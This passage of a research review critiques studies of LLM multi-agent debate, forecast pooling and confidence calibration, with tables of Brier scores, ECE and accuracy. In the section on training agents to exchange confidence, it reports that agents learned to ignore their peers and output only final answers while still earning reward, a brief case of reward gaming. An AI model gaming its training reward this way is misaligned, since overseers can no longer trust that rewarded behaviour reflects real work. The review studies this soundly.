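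If the information was useless, the groups had nothing to pool, so the experiment didn't test whether pooling works. The gain in diverse groups would then have to come from the models themselves, for example from differences in their background knowledge or in how they read the question.

But the check was not very sensitive. In the diverse condition, full information improved log loss by an estimated 0.038, nearly twice the gain from deliberation, but the standard error was 0.039. An error that large suggests the regression did not account for which question each forecast belonged to. This matters because Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in forecasting performance to differences in difficulty between questions. Comparing forecasts of the same question with and without information would give a much clearer answer.

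### What the scores leave open

Schneider and Schramm also plotted calibration curves, which show how often events happened at each level of stated probability. The curves from before and after deliberation mostly overlapped, with no consistent improvement or decline. The largest departure was in identical groups with shared information, where forecasts near 80% were far off after deliberation. One such point is weak evidence, since chance alone would typically put a bin of 20 forecasts about 9 points off.

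The study doesn't split the scores into reliability and resolution, so it isn't known which improved in the diverse groups. Their Brier score fell from 0.162 to 0.153, and since the calibration curves barely moved, resolution is the likelier source. Uniform hedging is an unlikely explanation, because moving every forecast toward 50% would have made the losses on different questions more alike, but log loss varied slightly more after the exchange in all four conditions. The forecasts probably became more extreme. This came with better scores in the diverse groups, but in the identical groups it looks more like inflated confidence.

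The forecasts and code are public, so anyone could test this. The most useful tests would compare the final forecasts with recalibrated independent ones, and check whether the average probability moved differently for events that happened and events that didn't. Other ways of combining the first forecasts would also be worth trying. A median of three ignores how far the outer two are from the middle, so an average of the log-odds might capture some of the gain without any discussion.

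The existing data can't settle whether reconsidering alone improves forecasts. Copies of the same model also had a second chance to think and didn't benefit, which suggests that reconsidering alone wasn't enough, but they too had read peers' forecasts. A self-reflection control that runs the second prompt without the peers' analyses would answer the question.

### Identical models with different documents

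In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested pooling with evidence that clearly mattered. Three GPT-5.4-mini agents answered 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Each question came with up to 30 documents. Their system, InfoDelphi, shows all three agents the most relevant half and divides the rest among them. It then averages the agents' log-odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%, to produce the final forecast.

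| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided documents, one exchange | 0.178 |
| Divided documents, two exchanges | 0.196 |
| All documents shared, one exchange | 0.193 |
| Divided documents, exchange of forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |

On these figures, copies of one model can benefit from deliberation if they have read different things and explain their reasons. The benefit of exchanging reasons is fairly well supported, because it also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose score improved from 0.184 to 0.163. The benefit of dividing the documents is less well supported, because Li and colleagues' three runs of the main system had an average score of 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the advantage over shared documents could be luck.

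Answering many of these questions was also closer to looking up a fact than to forecasting, since the documents could date from any time before the market settled. One question asked whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to a token sale. An agent that had read about heavy demand put the probability at 86%. Another had a document showing that the market had already resolved to "No", and after the exchange the first agent lowered its estimate to 11%. The agents pooled their information successfully, much as a group does when it solves a hidden profile, but this is little evidence of how deliberation affects forecasts of uncertain events.

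Exchanging reasons could also strengthen a shared mistake. All three agents gave a 98% chance that Israel would strike Iran by November 30, citing reports of strikes in June. After reading one another's reasons, they raised their forecasts to 99.5% or more. The market resolved to "No", probably because its rules didn't count the June strikes. The reports came from different documents but described the same event, so the agents' agreement added no evidence.

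Disagreement between forecasts can also show where to look for new evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a supervisor model that reads ten forecasts, identifies where they conflict and searches the web to resolve the conflicts. The Brier score was 0.1125 with the supervisor and 0.1199 without aggregation. Murphy tried a version of this method on different questions, and it did worse than a plain average.

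### Different models at the World Cup

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before they were decided. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first forecast alone, then chatted in short messages until they agreed on a winner and a probability. The researchers scored the probability given to the team that Polymarket favored. Averaging the forecasts of four deliberating groups gave a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.184 for averaging the 12 independent forecasts.

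Discussion raised confidence mainly in favorites that went on to win. In the published forecasts for each event, the average probability rose from 64.0% to 65.5% for favorites that won and from 58.2% to 58.3% for favorites that lost. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Only nine favorites lost, so a few matches could have changed this pattern.

The models were also far too cautious about favorites in general. Before discussion, they gave favorites an average 63% chance of winning, but 80% of them won. Adding 17 percentage points to every independent forecast would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.156, a much larger improvement than deliberation achieved. Nobody could have known beforehand to add that much, since even Polymarket's prices implied about 30 wins for favorites, and they won 35. But almost any general rise in confidence would have improved the score at this tournament.

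Part of the rise may have come from a change in the question. Models working alone divided 100% among all the teams, while groups had to name a winner and give only its probability. Naming a winner first might make that team seem more likely to win, especially with four teams to choose from. The average probability for the favorite rose by 2.7 points on the four-team questions and by 0.6 points on the matches. The 12 four-team questions, 11 of which the favorite won, account for about 70% of the improvement in the Brier score.

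The best model, Gemini, still made significantly more accurate forecasts alone than the groups did, although it was the weakest of the three models in two of the researchers' other tasks. No groups of identical models forecast the World Cup, so the experiment doesn't show whether diversity caused the gain there.

### Updating on a human crowd

In the earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, models received human forecasts instead of forecasts from other models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, giving a range of probabilities for each. They then received the human participants' median forecast, with a reminder that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

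GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The further a model's forecast was from the crowd's, the more it changed, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. When the crowd's forecast fell inside a model's range, the model became more certain, and GPT-4's average range narrowed from 17.8 points to 14.2.

However, a plain average of each model's first forecast and the crowd's scored 0.13, significantly better than the 0.14 for the model's own update. The models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amounts.

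Newer models also tend to follow crowd forecasts when they can see them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models given market data stayed close to the market's probabilities. Some, most noticeably Llama 4 Scout, gave less extreme probabilities than the market when the market's were close to 0 or 1.

A good crowd forecast is hard for a model to improve on. Murphy gave an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro the market price and let it search the web. On 200 market questions, it scored 2.3 points better than the price alone on a 100-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant. Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, each tested on half of those questions and also given the price, scored slightly worse than the price alone.

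## Systems that correct and exchange confidence scores

GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing a human crowd's forecast, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's would have been more accurate. Similarly, in systems that combine discussion with recalibration, weighted votes or extra training, confidence scores may improve even if the discussion contributes little.

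### Why talk among copies may change nothing

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a reason to expect little from the exchange itself. Their proof, like their analysis of "self" and "peer" labels, represents an agent's belief as a count for each option. The agent's chance of choosing an option is that option's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an option's count for every agent that chose it, including itself.

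Suppose five copies of a model each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding these answers to the counts gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a single debate, chance can raise the copies' belief in the right answer to 80% if all five answer correctly, or lower it to 40% if only one does. But the expected probability of a right answer stays at 60% for any number of rounds, because the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after each round equals its current value.

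The agents still become more alike because they have all seen the same answers. In this example, the chance that two agents agree rises from 52% to 54% after one round. Agreement can therefore grow without a good argument changing any agent's answer. The accuracy of a majority vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7% because the agents' errors are no longer independent.

This result goes further than the conservation of expected evidence, under which real evidence still tends to raise the probability of true claims. In the counting model, peers' answers don't have this tendency, because a copy's answer is only another sample of an opinion the agent already holds, even though the agent counts it as new evidence.

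The proof assumes that agents start with the same beliefs, that every answer counts equally, and that agents respond only to answers, not to the reasons for them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) states the first condition more generally, requiring the average belief of the peers an agent hears from to equal the agent's own.

### Voting compared with debate

Voting on independent answers works under a different assumption, that the right answer is the single most likely one. If there are *K* options, *N* agents and a gap of Δ between the probabilities of the right answer and the runner-up, and *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote succeeds with a probability of at least

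1 − exp[−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²]

With four options and a gap of 10 percentage points, the formula requires more than 400 agents, so Choi and colleagues derive a separate bound for small groups. If a misconception is the most likely answer, adding agents makes the group more likely to choose it.

They also compared voting with three forms of debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model:

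| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, best average of any form | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

These averages suggest that voting accounts for all of the gain. For Qwen, though, much of the gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best form of debate scored 76%. On the five tasks that required no calculation, the same form of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%.

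### Where the argument stops applying

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside a seemingly opposing one by Hu and co-authors, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. They show that expected correctness is higher after a round with a response strongly consistent with the truth than after a round without one. That result alone is compatible with the counting model. In the example with five copies, belief in the right answer falls to 30% if no agent answers correctly, but only to 40% if one does.

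A real conflict arises once agents can evaluate arguments. *Learning from Self-Debate* adds a term to the counting model for an agent's own critique of what it reads. If that critique favors the right answer on average, the expected probability of answering correctly rises. In the word problem about gems, for example, an agent could check the other agent's algebra instead of counting its vote.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the unchanging expectation as a null model and reports that practical debates can depart from it, with gains that depend on the agents' initial answers. Here, too, the theorem is most useful as a baseline for systems that break one of its assumptions.

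### ConfMAD: showing agents each other's scores

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 and let the two models see each other's confidence. In their system, ConfMAD, each model answers alone and then gives two more responses, taking turns with the other. Its confidence is either a stated number or the token probability of its answer.

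ConfMAD recalibrates each score before it enters the transcript, using a map fitted to first-round answers on separate questions. One version uses Platt scaling, and another uses histogram binning, which replaces a score with the share of past answers with similar scores that were correct. The prompt includes an instruction, partly in capital letters, to pay special attention to the scores. At the end, the more confident model's answer becomes the group's answer.

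The table averages the results over the two pairs of models and four benchmarks:

| Scores shown to the models | Accuracy | ECE of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | not reported |
| Token probability, raw | 74.4% | 0.267 |
| Token probability, Platt scaling | 76.0% | 0.030 |
| Token probability, histogram binning | 75.1% | 0.084 |
| Stated, raw | 75.1% | 0.232 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 76.3% | 0.095 |
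| Stated, histogram binning | 74.1% | 0.232 |

Removing calibration didn't consistently hurt accuracy. Using raw scores gave accuracy 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than Platt scaling on average, but slightly higher on competition mathematics when the partner was Llama. For stated confidence, raw scores also gave higher accuracy than histogram binning. Large differences in expected calibration error (ECE) accompanied small differences in accuracy.

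Platt scaling adjusts each model's scores with a separate function, so it can change which of the two models is more confident. Lin and Hooi looked at cases where only one model was right and the scores differed. For GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on general-knowledge questions, the right model had the higher token-probability score 61% of the time before recalibration and 67% after it. In the disagreements that remained after the first exchange, the figures were 27% and 57%, so the wrong model usually had the higher raw score.

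A calibration map fitted before discussion may not suit the scores models give after it. Histogram binning has an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero on the questions used to fit it, but the final ECE for stated confidence was no better than with raw scores. Discussion may have changed how often answers with a given score were correct, although the map might have fitted new questions badly even without discussion.

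The comparison with "no scores" gives ConfMAD an advantage, because when two models disagree, ConfMAD picks the more confident model's answer, while the system without scores picks one at random. This difference doesn't affect the accuracy of each model's own final answer. With Platt-scaled token probabilities as the scores, that accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, from 72.4% to 75.6% on average, so seeing the scores does seem to have helped the models choose. This result isolates the effect of sharing scores during a discussion, but the effect of the discussion itself remains unknown because no condition simply took the more confident of two independent answers.

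*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found less benefit from shared confidence. The agents solved puzzles in which knights tell the truth, knaves lie and spies may do either. Letting agents see one another's self-reported confidence brought limited gains, and the strength and diversity of the models mattered most. These agents exchanged raw confidence scores, while ConfMAD did best with recalibrated ones.

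### Training models to exchange confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes both the answers that start a debate and how agents use confidence. The researchers sample ten answers from a model and start the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

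The selection makes the initial vote share less informative. If B is the answer in eight of the ten samples, C in one and D in one, the debate starts with three Bs, a C and a D. Support for B drops from 80% to 60% before any agent reads another's answer.

The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train agents to state calibrated confidence and respond to that of others. Let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *w* be the stated confidence, converted from a scale of 0 to 10. The confidence reward is

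*r*_conf = (λ/*R*_max) × [*z* log *w* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *w*)]

and the total reward is λ₁*z* + λ₂*r*_conf. The part in brackets is log loss with its sign reversed, so accurate confidence earns the most. The other symbols are constants that set the size of each part, and in training a right answer counted for more than well-calibrated confidence.

In the counting model, confidence now determines how much an answer adds to the count. Suppose right answers in the five-copy example have a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. The expected probability of a right answer then rises from 60% to 64% in one round. If every answer has a weight of 0.5, the probability stays at 60%, so lowering confidence uniformly doesn't help.

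The next table averages accuracy over six benchmarks. Every debate in it ends with a majority vote:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from diverse answers, no training | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with the confidence reward | 75.5% | 70.9% |
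| Diverse answers, trained with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary debate comes from diverse first answers, which require no training. Adding the confidence reward to training improved accuracy by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama, but these differences are small and have no error bars. A vote among all ten sampled answers would also have been a fairer baseline for the diverse debates than a vote among five.

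Training improved the confidence that single models stated on hard questions, raising AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. However, the reported Brier scores are hard to believe. Qwen's score of 0.046 at 58% accuracy would require almost perfect separation of right and wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.754 is far from that. None of these figures shows whether confidence improved during the debates.

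One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the exchange. The trained agents started from first answers written by the untrained model, so any advantage had to come from later rounds. They corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than the untrained agents did. But they might have done so without reading their peers' responses, since training also rewarded right answers. The experiment did not test the trained model reconsidering alone or voting without a debate.

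The training process gives some reason for doubt. Agents began to ignore their peers and write only a final answer, which suggests that they could earn the reward without engaging with others. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This encourages agents to mention their peers, but it can't ensure that they use what the peers wrote.

### Combining scores from before and after an exchange

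*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) combines the confidence of two models after a single exchange. Each model answers alone, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The main method first calibrates all the confidence scores, then keeps a model's first answer unless the exchange has raised the log-odds of its confidence by more than a fitted threshold.

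The method then combines the two remaining scores. If the models agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger and takes the more confident model's answer. For example, scores of 80% and 70% give a joint confidence of 90% if the models agree and 63% if they disagree.

To avoid counting shared evidence twice, Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by a discount factor fitted on separate questions. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two models that give the same answer with 80% and 70% confidence get a joint confidence of only 81%.

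The discount reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence. It is a form of temperature scaling, so it left the ranking of answers almost unchanged. It can't identify which agreements came from repeated evidence. It also doesn't measure the effect of the exchange, because two models can share errors without communicating.

The experiments covered 30 pairs of open models on five tasks, including yes-or-no questions, stance detection and college-level science. The main measure of discrimination was the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. The table shows the median advantage of the full method, in percentage points:

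| Compared with | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The better single model | 6.11 | 4.67 |
| Debate on every question | 8.40 | 5.01 |
| Debate only when the models disagree | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Combining first answers, with no exchange | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The last row shows that discussion contributed very little. Elahi and colleagues describe combining first answers alone as substantially less effective, but discussion added only 0.08 points in one comparison, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.45 points in the other, which was. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of the gain over a single model. Nearly all of the improvement came from combining two models' scores, which doesn't require discussion.

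A median over all the pairs can hide tasks where the exchange had a larger effect. Ordinary debate raised an accuracy measure by 4.4 points on the college-level science questions and lowered it by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the other four tasks. On the science questions, a weighted vote over all four answers (two from before the exchange and two from after) produced the best ranking.

### Why vote share can be too low or too high

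Vote share is a natural measure of confidence for larger groups, but its meaning depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 20 agents each have a 40% chance of answering correctly. If their errors scatter evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer gets about eight votes and each wrong one about two. The right answer therefore usually wins, but with only about 40% of the vote.

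If all the mistaken agents share one misconception, the wrong answer gets about 12 votes and usually wins, with a vote share of 60%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but vote share now greatly overstates accuracy. The difference between scattered and matching errors may explain why independent agents' vote share understated accuracy on school mathematics, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are more likely to produce matching errors.

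Discussion can also make agents' errors more correlated. Huang and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong together. The correlation was about 0.35 when agents answered separately. Debate raised it by 0.12, and a chain, in which each agent sees all the earlier answers, raised it by 0.18. At a correlation of 0.35, five agents carry about as much information as 2.1 uncorrelated agents. That number falls to about 1.7 after debate and about 1.6 in a chain.

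Using the same model added another 0.10 to the correlation, and using the same style of prompt added only 0.01, so giving copies of a model different prompts seems to do little to make their errors independent. The 0.10 is uncertain, though, because the model accounted for almost none of the variation between pairs in the same analysis.

### CAGE-CAL: modeling who influenced whom

Huang and colleagues designed CAGE-CAL to estimate how likely a panel's answer is to be right, given how its agents came to agree. They built the panels from four small open models and five prompt styles. Each panel answers a question once with communication and once without, and CAGE-CAL represents each run as a graph.

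Each node in the graph is an agent. Links connect agents that saw each other's answers or tended to fail together on similar training questions. Larger groupings connect agents that share a model, a prompt style or an answer. A neural network trained on questions with known answers compares the two graphs and outputs a probability that the panel is right.

These are the averages over five benchmarks and five arrangements, one of which has no communication:

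| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share, best simple recalibration | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, the strongest earlier trained method | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Simple recalibration achieved most of the reduction in ECE but didn't improve discrimination. CAGE-CAL's higher AUROC shows that the panels' answers contained useful information that the vote share left out.

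Little of that information came from comparing the runs with and without communication. A network given only the run with communication had an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the run without communication raised it to 0.819. The largest gain over DiscoUQ-LLM, from 0.659 to 0.905, was on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that mixes 23 kinds of task. CAGE-CAL also receives a numerical summary of each answer's meaning, so part of what it learned may be which kinds of task are hard.

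CAGE-CAL did stay better calibrated on unfamiliar patterns of communication. On an arrangement absent from training, its ECE averaged 0.066, while DiscoUQ-LLM's more than doubled to 0.158. Using CAGE-CAL's confidence to choose among all five arrangements' answers to each question raised accuracy to 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed arrangement, but this requires running all five.

### What communication changed in these panels

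Comparing raw vote share across arrangements, without CAGE-CAL, better isolates the effect of discussion. Its average ECE was 0.180 without communication, 0.146 after a debate and 0.195 in a chain. Debate inflates vote share by raising agreement, which may have reduced ECE because vote share had been too low on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues don't give the AUROC of vote share for each arrangement, so it is unclear whether debate also made vote share better at identifying wrong answers.

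They do report how often agents' answers changed between correct and incorrect compared with the run without communication. In one arrangement, a single "hub" agent reads everyone else's answers, and the others answer alone. On TruthfulQA, 23% of agents that had been right without communication were wrong in the hub arrangement. Huang and colleagues attribute such changes to communication, but nearly all of these agents saw nobody else's answer. Most of the changes must therefore be random variation between runs, which makes the hub arrangement a useful baseline for debate:

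| Benchmark | Right to wrong, hub | Right to wrong, debate | Wrong to right, hub | Wrong to right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6% | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| TruthfulQA | 23% | 26% | 6% | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17% | 19% | 13% | 20% |
| GSM8K | 6% | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13% | 15% | 20% | 29% |

Debate caused few errors beyond those expected from chance and corrected many more answers. Some corrections may have come just from answering a second time, because debaters answered twice and most agents in the hub arrangement answered once. Others probably came from weaker models adopting stronger models' answers. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when an agent's peers are, on average, no better informed than the agent.
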